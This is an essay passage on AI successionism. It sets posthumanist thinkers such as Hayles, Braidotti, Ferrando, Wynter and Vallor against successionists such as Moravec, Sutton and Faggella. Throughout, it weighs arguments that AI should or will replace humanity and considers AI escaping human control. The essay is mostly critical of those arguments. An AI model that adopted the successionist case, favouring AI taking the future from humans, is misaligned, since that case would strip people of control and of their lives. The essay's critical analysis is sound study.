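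In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) proposes an "integrated cognitive framework" that covers humans, other living things and some computational media, including AI. She defines cognition as processing information in a context that connects it to meaning, and she thinks it does not require consciousness. A bacterium that moves towards food or away from a toxin qualifies, because the signal matters to its survival. Meaning also depends on what biologists call an organism's *umwelt*, the world as its species perceives it. Hayles and her dog can both see a squirrel, but the dog also perceives smells that she never notices.

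Hayles's most concrete case is gene editing. When a virus attacks certain bacteria, they copy pieces of its DNA into their own and later use the copies to recognise the virus and cut it up. Scientists adapted this defence into the editing technique CRISPR-Cas9, which doctors now use to treat sickle cell anaemia. In a review of Hayles's book for the British Society for Literature and Science, Catherine Bowden writes that Hayles sees the technique as a joint achievement of human and bacterial cognition, which neither could have managed alone. "Joint" is perhaps generous, since the bacteria did not aim to treat disease, but the scientists did not invent the mechanism.

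Hayles thinks language models have a "conceptual umwelt" that comes from human writing. They have no awareness of the servers they run on or where those servers are. Colleagues used to tell her that a model's output has meaning only because people project meaning onto it. She now considers this untenable because so many people rely on AI for information and insight. Their reliance is weak evidence, since people also rely on thermometers, and it shows only that the output means something to its users. Her claim that a language model's world consists of what people have written is better supported, and it implies that the model depends heavily on humans.

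Larsen (2026), in a review of *Bacteria to AI*, quotes Hayles's call for humans to act as guardians of "all cognitive beings, biological as well as technical", which they can do only if they continue to exist. Hayles's view that AI is a cogniser does not lead her to successionism, though it may seem to support it. However, anyone who says that technical beings have a welfare has already granted the successionist that things can go well or badly for an AI.

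### The argument from inseparability

None of these five set out to refute AI successionism, but it is easy to build an argument against it from their work:

1. For AI to succeed humanity, AI has to go on existing after humanity has gone.
2. It can do this only if it is separable from humans and from the living world that supports them.
3. AI is not separable in this way, because it is an assemblage of human labour, data, minerals, water and energy.
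4. Therefore AI cannot succeed humanity.

To see what the third premise means, suppose somebody asks a chatbot why her tomato plants are wilting. The reply depends on gardeners who wrote about tomatoes and on workers who rated earlier versions of the model. It also depends on chips made from refined silicon and metals, a power station, a cooling system and technicians who replace broken parts. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, which applies posthumanist theory to AI, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) say that data centres, energy grids, training texts and chat interfaces are an AI's body. Braidotti adds the living world in an essay for the Berggruen Institute, where she says that even, and especially, the most technological sites depend on soil, temperature, light, water and bacteria to function.

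In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2025) uses this picture to argue against the idea of succession. He describes AI as a composite of harvested data, users' labour and habits, and global inequalities, with ordinary users a working part of it, often without knowing it. He thinks it is a mistake to look for an AI's intelligence inside a robot, a chatbot or a computer, as though AI systems were creatures that had arrived in human society. He explicitly opposes the idea that "we are on an evolutionary journey from human to posthuman", since on his account there is no new creature for humans to evolve into or give way to.

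Mühlhoff, however, calls the assemblage view an ethical stance, and says it is worth adopting because it opens up criticism, not because it is truer than the alternatives. He sees no point in telling people who believe an AI acts autonomously that they are mistaken, and would rather ask where the belief came from and who profits from it. He remarks in passing that treating AI as a humanlike agent is metaphysically wrong, but he does not base his argument on that.

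This makes him awkward to cite in defense of the third premise, because a successionist can reply that a description chosen for its political usefulness cannot show that separation is impossible. Hayles makes a similar point about framing, using forests in which researchers have installed digital sensors. One can think of the forest as part of a digital system, or of the sensors as part of the forest, which is then a kind of computing device itself, and the two descriptions suggest different duties. In the same way, one can describe AI as part of human society or people as parts of a system that AI increasingly runs. The choice of description affects what people notice, but it doesn't determine whether the servers would keep running if the people were gone.

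The first premise also limits the argument to a future in which humans no longer exist. If people lived on as AI's dependants, AI would not have to be separable from them. Medieval landowners, for example, held power over their serfs while depending on them for food.

In *We Are Already Post-Human*, Gardels (2026) reports Hayles's view that people live in deep symbiosis with computational media, and adds that if these all crashed, advanced societies could not transport food, fly planes or operate the stock market. This is evidence that people cannot do without computers, but the entanglement argument requires that computers cannot do without people. People's dependence on computers also makes it harder for a society to resist its machines, because it cannot switch them off.

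Gardels also suggests that this condition puts people partway to the Singularity, which he defines as the full fusion of humans and intelligent machines, and he quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly as saying that we are already in it. His essay shows how readily someone can start from entanglement and arrive at a merger. Hayles does not go that far. She rejects the idea of uploading human consciousness, and she told Love & Philosophy that the title *How We Became Posthuman* was ironic, because saying that everyone has already become posthuman is a gross simplification.

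### Whether individuals disappear into their relations

If everything consists of relations, it may be hard to say who would lose anything if AI replaced humanity. The worry is sharper in a flat ontology, where a woman and a rack of servers are equally real parts of the same web of relations. Swapping one for the other might then look like nothing worse than a change in the web's pattern. Critical posthumanists disagree about whether their ontology is flat.

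In her essay for the Berggruen Institute, Braidotti calls her position "not a flat ontology, but a material differential one". She holds that everything is material but that different beings have different features, and she wants to rethink the features, values and pleasures particular to humans without putting humans back at the centre. Herbrechter cites her motto that we are all in this together as an example of the field's leaning towards flat ontologies, but the second half of the motto is that we are not all one and the same.

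Herbrechter has his own reservations about flattening. He thinks feminist new materialists too easily confuse individuality with individualism, the belief in an autonomous person who owes nothing to anyone. He prefers to call each of us a "singularity", a term he takes from the philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy and uses to mean a being that is unique but exists only among others (unrelated to Kelly's Singularity). He says bodies have fuzzy edges at the level of microbes, but there is still a life that experiences itself as one. He believes this is probably true of most biological beings. He would possibly extend solidarity to technological life forms too, provided nobody places them above biodiversity and the need to preserve it.

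Hayles reaches much the same position using an example from Tolstoy. When Anna Karenina throws herself in front of a train, all the bacteria in her body die with her. Because this is against the bacteria's interest, Hayles concludes that Anna must have made the decision as an individual. She argues that theorists who say no one can draw a boundary around an organism ignore all the ways in which creatures do act as individuals. She wants a middle position, in which people sometimes act as individuals and sometimes as collections of organisms.

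All three writers keep some room for particular beings, so the dispute is narrower than the labels suggest. An opponent of replacement can therefore say that each of 8 billion people would lose a life. But keeping that room also rules out the strongest form of the argument from inseparability. If Anna Karenina is distinct from bacteria that she has lived with since birth, then an AI can be distinct from the people who built it, even if it has never had to manage without them. Whether it could manage without them is a practical question about what AI needs and who can supply it.

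### Relations that do harm

Even if AI could never do without people, people might still fare very badly. Hayles points out that biologists count parasitism, in which one species benefits at the other's expense, as a form of symbiosis. The term covers a bird that perches on a cow and eats insects, the bacteria in the human gut, and also a tapeworm. She warns that it is risky to become so entangled with a partner that you cannot live without it. Herbrechter observes that every body sustains itself by ingesting others, so eating is as good an example of entanglement as nursing a child.

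Certain wasps lay their eggs inside living caterpillars. A growing larva cannot survive without its host, but it typically kills the host once it no longer needs it. An observer who noticed only the larva's dependence might wrongly expect the two to live together peacefully for a long time.

Extinct species can be entangled with living ones too. Neanderthals are extinct, but they had children with modern humans tens of thousands of years ago, and most people outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from them. A successionist might say that humanity would similarly live on in AIs that had learned from its books. In a sense it would, but this would not help the people who had died.

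The mitochondrion is not an entirely comforting example for people who hope to merge with AI, because humans could end up in its position. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria. Since the merger it has lost most of their genes, many of them to the cell's nucleus, and it can no longer live on its own. The partnership has lasted for more than a billion years, but the mitochondrion is now a component of the cell.

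Entanglement is therefore no protection to anyone without a further claim about how the parties ought to treat each other. Haraway adds the obligations of kinship, Braidotti an ethics of care, and Hayles the duties of a guardian. These commitments would forbid wiping out humanity, and even someone who thinks AI and humans are entirely separate could hold any of them.

### Dependence that ends

Some of AI's needs also depend less than others on people continuing to exist. Human writing made today's language models possible, but human extinction would not erase the files that already exist. AI will always need minerals and energy, and probably something to carry away heat, but these come from the planet and the sun. A machine is less closely tied to the living world than Braidotti suggests. A data centre needs stable ground and cooling, and it would keep running if every bee died, at least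 until food shortages affected the people who maintain it.

The most important tie is human labour. People mine the ores, make the chips, lay the cables and repair the servers, so the argument that AI is inseparable from humans holds only to the extent that AI cannot take over this work.

Herbrechter calls AI "still pretty 'stupid' in many respects" and doubts that it will ever replace humans unless they let it, by becoming more like artificial intelligences themselves. He says that whenever people accept that AI does something as well as they do, they give up a piece of themselves and become more dependent.

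Evidence from late 2026 makes his forecast look doubtful. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to results published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Before its release, the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out in a form that a computer can check.

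Freelance projects differ from a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 also fell short of a professional's standard on nearly six in ten of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

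More importantly, the index covers only work that someone can do remotely. A perfect score would not show that AI could run a copper mine or rewire a substation. Anthropic reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but the supply chain behind every data centre still relies on a great many people. A sixteenfold improvement at remote work within about a year doesn't establish when that will change, but it makes "AI will never manage without us" a poor basis for arguing against succession.

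Partial dependence would not protect many people either, so the entanglement argument could be sound and nearly everyone could still disappear. Suppose automation removed 99% of the human work in AI's supply chain, and the remaining 1% was impossible to automate. AI would still be inseparable from humans, because everything would stop without that 1%. But it would need only one in every hundred of the workers it needs now, and it would not need people outside the supply chain, such as the workers' grandparents or their children's teachers.

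### The part of the argument that survives

The claim that AI can never be separated from humans fails, or at least nobody has established it. The more modest claim that AI cannot be separated from humans now is well supported, and it counts against anyone who speaks as though humanity could step aside today. If everybody died tomorrow, the power stations would shut down and nobody would restart them, so the AIs would soon stop, and whatever value a successionist saw in them would be lost.

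Entanglement also means that replacement would destroy more than humanity. Maize can barely reproduce without people, because its kernels stay wrapped in a husk on the cob until somebody removes and plants them. Dairy cows and many breeds of dog would also do badly. Many wild species would flourish without us, so this isn't a decisive argument against replacement, even for somebody who cares equally about all species. But a calculation that includes only humans and AIs leaves out many of the creatures that replacement would affect.

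The most useful argument that still holds is a reply to Page's claim that digital life is the next step in evolution. Herbrechter accepts that AI might come to have a life of its own, and he calls this a danger. He thinks the danger exists because "certain people, corporations and institutions" want such a thing and are pushing the technology towards it, not because the technology has an inner drive to come alive. If AI ever becomes able to outlast humanity, it will be because people made it independent of them by automating the mines, chip factories, power stations and repair crews. Each of these projects has a budget and an owner. A company that decides to replace the last repair crew in a data centre cannot attribute that decision to evolution, and other people are entitled to ask for its reasons.

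## Plurality: which humans are replaced, and who decides

If a company that makes AI independent of people must justify this to other people, it matters who those people are. Successionists tend to say that "we" should hand the future over to AI, but a small number of engineers, executives and investors would do the handing over, and AI would replace everybody. Successionists have to assume that somebody has the right to make this handover, which depends on whether the small group can act for everybody else.

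Critical posthumanists have spent decades studying how the word "humanity" lets some people speak for the rest, so they have most to add on the question of which humans are replaced and who decides. Humanists find them least helpful on this question, because a theorist who distrusts everyone who speaks for humanity may leave nobody to defend it.

### Why Braidotti rejects both replacement and "the defence of humanity"

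In *Posthuman Ethics for AI*, Braidotti (2025) complains that the transhumanists of the big technology companies are not content with being human and would rather "enhance, redesign, and replace" as soon as possible. She is also dissatisfied with general appeals to "the defence of humanity". On their own, these two quotations could suggest that she refuses to take sides.

The positions fit together because she has the same complaint about both. She thinks companies that promise to liberate or improve "the human" assume a single human with a single set of needs, which she calls "pan-humanity". This assumption hides large differences in who has money, power and access to technology. People who appeal to the defence of humanity often assume the same single human, this time as a victim. Both groups leave out the people who never counted as fully human.

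Suppose a landlord plans to demolish a block of flats and build a better one. The residents' association, which the penthouse owners run, offers to negotiate on behalf of "the residents". A woman in the basement can oppose the demolition and still refuse to let the association speak for her. It has ignored her damp walls for years and might accept a deal that rehouses only the upper floors.

Braidotti worries about how people would be selected for enhancement. Writing as a feminist and a member of the LGBTQ+ community, she asks who gets to be improved, by which procedures and for what purpose. The same questions apply to any AI succession that some people survive. If only a few humans merged with the machines or lived on as their dependants, somebody would have to choose them. If everybody died, there would be no selection, and her argument would have to rest on who had the authority to decide.

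She cites face recognition, automated border control and drones that pick out suspects as evidence that AI already treats people unequally. She says these systems favour whatever matches the dominant pattern in their data and treat the rest as "error" or "noise". This is plausible, but she gives no figures, and she goes too far in saying that AI programmes "attempt to eradicate" difference. A face-recognition system can fail more often on Black faces just because its designers used an unrepresentative set of photographs, which is as real a harm as deliberate exclusion but needs a different remedy.

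She is also somewhat imprecise about who holds which views. Her essay for the Berggruen Institute calls Musk the most visible political spokesperson of transhumanism, although Page called him a speciesist for siding with people. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a billionaire can speak up for humanity without having asked other people what they want.

### Many ways to become posthuman, including none

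Braidotti says she is all in favour of "posthuman transformation", as long as it comes with participation, consultation and regulation. She wants governments to regulate AI, for instance along the lines the European Commission has proposed, and local communities to build alternatives to the big companies' systems, with open access, decentralised networks and room for minority voices. She is encouraged by the artists, hackers and activists who have been turning digital technology against its owners since the 1990s.

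In a piece for the Berggruen Institute, she adds that people should resist a "one-size-fits-all model of posthuman evolution". Different communities could choose different relationships with enhancement and machines. She thinks many Indigenous nations are leading the way through data sovereignty (a people's control over data about itself) and laws that give rights to nature. A community could also refuse to become posthuman, and she imagines some "Earthlings" voting to stay unenhanced and look after the planet.

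The right to refuse has the clearest consequences for replacement. Towns could differ on enhancement, with one paying for memory implants and the next banning them, but no town could opt out of a future in which AI dominated the planet, let alone one in which humans had died out. A successionist who respected the right to refuse would have to leave those who refused in control of their own future for as long as they wanted, so AI would replace only the people who agreed to it.

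Successionists could reply that they are a community too. Ten thousand engineers, for example, might declare that building a successor is their own way of becoming posthuman. Braidotti doesn't explain what should happen when one community's experiment ends another's. She needs a rule that no community may impose an irreversible choice on people outside it, and her demand that people decide "collectively and democratically" about technology suggests such a rule. But AI affects people everywhere, so a pluralist ends up needing some institution that can act for all of them.

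The two parts of the programme also conflict, because a regulator has to be able to stop a dangerous project, and open access and decentralised networks make projects harder to stop. Once thousands of groups have copies of a powerful model, nobody can recall it. Braidotti's concern about monopolies is reasonable when a handful of companies make most of the decisions, but a small group with an open model could also impose its choice on everyone else.

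Refusing AI also has disadvantages. A woman may have every right to avoid it and still find that her bank, employer and doctor assume she uses it. Her right would mean little unless somebody kept alternatives available, for example by requiring public offices to keep a staffed counter.

### Losing a crown that most people never wore

The philosopher Francesca Ferrando asks who "we" are in stories about hostile machines. Ferrando's essay appeared in English in 2022, in a volume from the European Commission's research centre, and in Russian in 2025 as *Кто боится искусственного интеллекта?* ("Who is afraid of artificial intelligence?"). Ferrando treats the usual story of an AI takeover as an anthropocentric fairy tale in which "we", the humans, wear a crown that stands for dominion over the planet, and our mechanical servants plot to steal it. The storytellers never specify which humans they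 mean. Ferrando points out that people whom racism or sexism has kept out of political life were never allowed to wear the crown, so they can't lose it.

Ferrando thinks "us against the machines" belongs with older oppositions, such as man and woman, white and black, or West and East, that helped some people dominate others. On this view, someone who fights AI to keep humans on top is defending the kind of hierarchy that placed some humans above others.

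The image of the crown fits AI dominance but not extinction, because someone who has never had power over anyone can still lose her life. A successionist could even use the image to argue that if most people have always lived under somebody else's rule, they may have little to lose by exchanging human rulers for artificial ones. For example, a family that has waited ten years for a permit because it won't bribe an official might well prefer a machine that doesn't take bribes.

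This argument is better than it may seem, and telling the family how lucky it is to have human officials would be a poor answer. But as long as people decide what the machine is for, the family has exchanged the official for whoever runs the system. If the machine has escaped everyone's control, the family has no more say than before and can no longer hope to vote anyone out. People can be used to having no say without having agreed to it.

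Ferrando also holds that AI has already taken over in one sense, because commercial food supplies rely heavily on it. The essay denies that this obliges anyone to accept the outcome. The same reply applies to Sutton, who claims that succession is inevitable and so advises against resisting it. People can't prevent old age, but they still have good reason to resist anyone who tries to speed it up.

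According to the English abstract, the danger lies in "the human intentions behind the creation and implementation of AI". That fits successionism, because successionists intend AI to replace humanity, but it is too strong as a general claim. Nobody intended the blackout of 2003, and a company that only meant to sell software could lose control of an AI. Ferrando does agree that AI needs a regulator, which would help against accidents as well as bad intentions.

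The essay's main example of a bad response is Neuralink, the company Musk co-founded in 2016 to connect brains to computers. Musk has warned that AI may treat people like pets unless they have such a connection. Ferrando objects to giving companies access to data from people's brains, and to the ultimatum that people must become technology or disappear. If people turn themselves into machines to compete with the machines they fear, they bring about what they were afraid of. Ferrando doesn't object to the devices themselves, and notes that doctors already use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease and some severe depression.

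Musk defends humanity against Page, but he also wants humans to become something else so that they can keep up with AI. This gives some support to Braidotti's suspicion of "the defence of humanity". It doesn't show that fear of an AI takeover always leads people to want this, because many who share the fear have called for companies to stop building such systems.

### "Man" as one culture's idea of the human

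In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003), the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter traces how one group came to stand for everyone. She argues that "Man" is a Western, middle-class idea of the human that "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself".

Wynter calls such ideas "genres" of the human. The New Inquiry's *Real Human Being* explains that each genre has its own aspirations and ways for people to relate to one another. In medieval Western Europe, the proper human was a Christian, and the outsiders were heretics and infidels. From the Renaissance to the eighteenth century, the rational citizen of a state took the Christian's place, and Europeans cast the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and enslaved Africans as his irrational opposites. Wynter cites the sixteenth-century Spanish writer Ginés de Sepúlveda, who thought that Spaniards differed from Indigenous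 Americans almost as much as humans differ from monkeys. A biological version of Man came next, supposedly the most evolved, with Black people supposedly the least.

Wynter opens her essay with Foucault's passage about man as a recent invention, but she doesn't hope for a world without people. Her subtitle begins "Towards the Human, After Man". She contrasts the well-being of Man with the well-being and full autonomy of the human species, and wants the species to come first. Global Social Theory quotes the scholar Katherine McKittrick, who describes this work as "undoing and unsettling – not replacing or occupying" Western ideas of the human. In an earlier interview, *The Re-Enchantment of Humanism* (2000), Wynter proposed a new humanism. A successionist who cited her on the end of Man would have to ignore what she hopes will follow it.

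Her boldest hypothesis is that struggles over race, class, gender and the climate are all parts of one conflict between Man and the human. She supports it with figures according to which 20% of the world's people own 80% of its resources and cause 75% of its pollution. These figures show how unequal the world was around 2000, but can't establish that the inequalities have a single cause.

By Wynter's figures, a minority of people did most of the polluting, which bears on a common reason for wanting humans gone. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes people who think the world would be better off without us because humans are wrecking the climate and driving other species extinct. Treating all of humanity as having forfeited its place would punish a great many people for what a richer minority did.

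Wynter's history also gives a reason to be wary of the claim that AI is more evolved than people and should therefore inherit the Earth. Colonisers used the same reasoning about the peoples they ruled. The parallel isn't exact, because colonisers ranked themselves at the top, while successionists rank all humans, including themselves, below AI. An argument also isn't false just because bad people once used it. But the people who made the earlier rankings were confident and wrong, and they benefited from those rankings. The people who build AI can also benefit from a ranking that favours it, at least in their own lifetimes.

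The literary scholar Zakiyyah Iman Jackson makes a similar argument against posthumanists themselves. In *Outer Worlds: The Persistence of Race in Movement "Beyond the Human"* (2015), she asks whose idea of humanity people mean to leave behind when they call for moving beyond the human. If being counted as human still depends on race, the call can bring back the Eurocentric outlook it was meant to remove. She has also criticised the posthumanists of the 1990s for sidestepping race, colonialism and slavery, although Black writers had been exposing the limits of "Man" long before.

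A refugee whose asylum claim rests on her human rights can't question the category of the human as safely as a professor with a secure passport can, because her humanity may be the only thing about her that an official can recognise. In *Becoming Human* (2020), Jackson argues that enslavers often did recognise the humanity of the people they enslaved but gave it the lowest rank, so she doesn't conclude that everyone should simply join the humanists. The refugee needs the official both to recognise her as human and to treat her as well as anyone else.

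Jackson's argument is not about AI succession, but it counts against the suggestion that humanity has had its turn and should now step aside, because many people haven't had much of a turn. If successionists made "because she is human" sound like a prejudice, as Page's insult does, the first people to suffer would be those with no wealth or citizenship to fall back on.

### Posthumanist arguments that help AI companies

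Some posthumanists welcomed generative AI, such as ChatGPT, because it seemed to undermine the humanist belief that only people can think or create. Cadman, Tanner and Pang argue in *Humanism strikes back?* (2025) that this early enthusiasm may strengthen the humanism it was meant to weaken. They distinguish two kinds of self-development. In the "post-dualist" kind, which is roughly what posthumanists usually have in mind, beings develop together and no sharp line separates mind from matter or humans from the rest of nature. In the "technical" kind, technology develops without human supervision. They say the technical kind differs from all other forms of material agency and that posthumanists need to examine it separately.

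A theorist who treats the two as the same might see an AI that rewrites its own code as another example of lively matter, like Bennett's power grid or the bacteria in a squid. That view would suit a successionist who wants the rise of AI to look like a natural process.

Chatbots are an example of how humanism might return to posthumanist thought. A chatbot says "I", reasons fluently, and appears to have neither a body nor anyone it depends on, so it closely resembles the autonomous individual that posthumanists have criticised for decades. Someone who praises it for blurring the line between people and machines may be helping to promote a copy of humanism's "Man". This criticism doesn't apply to every posthumanist, and it hardly applies to Herbrechter, who starts from scepticism about technology.

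In *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan sees a related danger in law. He objects that Braidotti presents the extension of legal standing to nonhumans as progressive in itself. Her examples come from nature, where the idea is attractive. But if factory robots had legal standing, a company might use it to defend itself against lawsuits over mass redundancies. If the profile a platform builds from someone's data had rights of its own, that person might find it harder to get the data back. Companies have long been legal persons, with results that Braidotti would be unlikely to welcome.

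Carrigan doesn't blame posthumanists for any of this, and says only that they have helped to make such claims seem less absurd. His current example is Character.AI, a chatbot company that argued in a US federal court that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the company relied on its users' right to receive speech and didn't claim that the chatbot had rights. His argument about who would benefit is stronger. A river with legal standing needs a guardian to speak for it, and the guardian of a company's AI would very probably be the company.

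Campaigners for AI rights therefore have to say who would exercise those rights. Otherwise, "handing over to AI" could in practice mean handing over to its owners. This doesn't settle whether an AI could deserve rights, because whether it can suffer doesn't depend on who would benefit if it could.

### The case for a new humanism

Humanists have a simpler complaint. They think people need to be able to say that humanity is worth keeping when somebody proposes to replace it, and they doubt that posthumanists can. Bakewell thinks that extreme posthumanists and transhumanists resemble each other, because both treat humanity as it is now as something to leave behind. She has in mind posthumanists who would like to see the Earth without people, so her objection doesn't apply to Braidotti's main position. It still applies in part, because Braidotti wants people to become something other than what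 they are, even if she lets them refuse.

Samuel, who attended the successionists' symposium for Vox, called in May 2026 for a new humanism before the successionists win. People who are left out when others speak for humanity are right to object. But if AI could soon replace humanity, and every discussion of how to prevent that turns into a dispute about who may speak for humanity, the replacement will go ahead, and the people who were left out will be replaced too.

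Posthumanists can answer part of this with the rule that nobody may kill or displace people without their consent. The rule protects every human without assuming that they all share an essence or an interest in the same future, and Braidotti could endorse it without contradicting her work.

The practical side of the objection is harder to answer. Braidotti is especially concerned to defend the rights of women, LGBTQ+ people, Indigenous, Black and colonised people, and nonhumans. An unemployed white man in Ohio could read that list and conclude that the campaign against replacement was not for him, although AI would replace him too and the campaign would need his vote.

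The philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, who gave the warning about going "one step further", tries to keep humanism without its old faults. In the same Vox interview, which also circulates as *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she tells Samuel that the humanism of the Renaissance and the Enlightenment is not good enough for the present. Its ideal was a rational, entirely self-determining individual who had risen above the networks of care that hold communities together, and she calls that ideal "heavily gendered and racialized".

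She also accepts that it was a mistake to place humans at the centre of all value. She thinks the mistake was forgetting that people depend on a much larger living system, and that their value is bound up with that of other living things.

Vallor doesn't want a fixed blueprint of the human either. She borrows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea of "autofabrication", or self-making. As far as anyone knows, only humans have to decide each morning whether to live differently from the day before or to keep the promises they have made. Successionists often ask what inspiring future their opponents offer. Vallor finds this demand unfair and says that survival is a positive future for a being whose future is under threat.

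Vallor's humanism leaves room for artificial minds. Samuel says she would be excited by a future with many kinds of intelligence, including animals, conscious AIs and augmented humans, and Vallor agrees that it sounds wonderful. Vallor sees no reason in principle why a machine could not have a mind, though she thinks that Anthropic's Claude only plays the part of one. She resents companies exploiting that excitement to sell products "disguised as minds".

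This view is very close to Braidotti's. Both reject the ideal of the self-sufficient rational man, stress human dependence on other living things, and accept sharing the planet with new kinds of beings. They differ mainly over whether to keep the word "humanism" and how readily to say "we".

Vallor's position has a weak point that Braidotti's lacks. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objected to calling AI "superhuman" because it has no consciousness, feeling or moral intelligence, and is only faster at solving problems. She was right that solving problems faster doesn't make a being worth more. But a case for humans that rests on what machines lack is vulnerable if machines acquire those things. Carrigan takes this concern from the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati, who argues that a humanism built on individual capacities will keep getting weaker as machines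 reproduce them. Donati would build it on relationships instead. A mother still matters to her son after a machine learns to give better advice, and he would not accept the machine in her place. Vallor's later emphasis on care and dependence is closer to Donati's view.

Herbrechter rejects both the new humanism and the conclusion that Vallor fears. He wants to resist what he calls the current "recentring" of the human, the urge to make the human great again, but he also says that humans have a special responsibility not to "argue themselves out of the picture" in a time of crisis.

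He opposes a new humanism on political grounds, because he thinks the promise to rebalance technology and humanity is the sort of ideology that has allowed technological capitalism to rule. Scientists believe they are working for the benefit of humanity and ethics committees ask companies to respect human dignity, but investors still decide what gets built. He says critical posthumanists have to find a way between a "reactionary eco-humanism" and a "techno-utopian nihilism".

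That is a fair description of a humanism that consists of kind words about dignity. It is less fair to Vallor, who blames the breakdown of institutions and wants people to repair the systems they depend on. Herbrechter uses a collective voice himself when he says that "we" should work for AI to assist "us". His distrust of humanism is also hard to maintain once people want a rule that binds every AI company. Its drafters have to say whom it protects, and a word narrower than "humans" would leave out some of the people Braidotti is worried about.

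## How transhumanists and AI successionists rank minds

AI successionists object to rules that protect humans just for being human. They would protect minds according to what those minds can do or feel, and they expect AI to rank above humans. Critical posthumanists answer that this keeps humanism's old hierarchy of beings and puts AI at the top. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what a given successionist measures, since they don't all measure the same thing.

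### The case for a successor

Hans Moravec, the roboticist who inspired Tegmark's "digital utopians", supplied much of the imagery. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 essay in which he wrote, "This is the end". He meant it cheerfully, and expected people to take pride in machines that would call themselves our descendants.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec explains why he expected machines to replace humans. People inherit genes from their parents and culture from everybody, he argues, and for a long time culture survived only in people's memories and skills. Libraries and then computers took over part of the work of preserving it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help, culture can continue without human biology. He calls this the "genetic takeover", and says the human race will have lost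 its place to "its own artificial progeny".

Moravec ranked minds by computing power. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book, he estimated that a computer would need to run a billion instructions per second to do the work of a human retina. He guessed that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much, or 10 trillion instructions per second. In one chart, he rated "natural and artificial organisms" by processing power and storage, placing laboratory computers level with insects and the largest supercomputers level with a mouse. He expected supercomputers to match a person in a little over twenty years and personal computers to do so in forty.

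The hardware arrived earlier than expected. Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations per second by about 2002, and a good graphics card could do roughly as much by 2017. Hardly anyone thinks a 2017 gaming computer was equal to a human, so processing power turned out to be a poor measure of a mind.

In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Moravec rejected the word "demise" for humanity's future. He said robots will be "a continuation of us" and no more our extinction than children are the extinction of their parents' generation. But children are people, and their parents die of old age whether or not they have children. In *Mind Children*, humanity loses its place because of the machines.

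Richard Sutton argues mainly that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he gives four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

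Recent events offer evidence both for and against the first step of Sutton's argument. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea. Wright reports that President Trump dismissed it as a conspiracy to benefit China. Sutton could cite Trump's response as an example of the lack of consensus he describes, but rivals can evidently agree on restraint without a world government. The last step is also doubtful, because intelligence doesn't reliably bring power even among humans.

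Sutton also thinks people should be glad. He lists four great stages from what he calls the point of view of the universe: dust and the stars it formed, planets, life, and now designed beings. He classes plants, animals and people as "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. The makers of a designed mind understand it and can therefore change it. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends embracing this transition with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

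Ranking design above replication is Sutton's own judgment rather than a known feature of the universe, and he designs minds for a living. Large language models are a poor example of his fourth stage, since the companies that train them don't fully understand how they work.

Sutton tells Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel answers that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton then agrees that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people could accept an inevitable change willingly but could not refuse it.

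Sutton added at a University of Toronto event that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* If AIs have interests of their own, he is right. People would then have a duty to free them, or not to build them for servitude, but no duty to give them the planet.

### "Potentia" and the Worthy Successor symposium

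Daniel Faggella relies less on the claim that succession is inevitable. He thinks building a successor is right, provided the successor is good enough. According to a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. His interview series, The Trajectory, is about which posthuman minds "deserve to steer the future".

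The successor is supposed to have more "potentia". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former believer in succession, takes the word to mean something like the spark of life. It comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who used it for a thing's own power to act. Readers of Spinoza often contrast it with *potestas*, power over others, and Faggella has written an essay on governing AI with both words in its title.

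In September 2025 Faggella held a Worthy Successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, a few months after a similar event in a San Francisco mansion. Vox's Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI there, and staff of think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that view.

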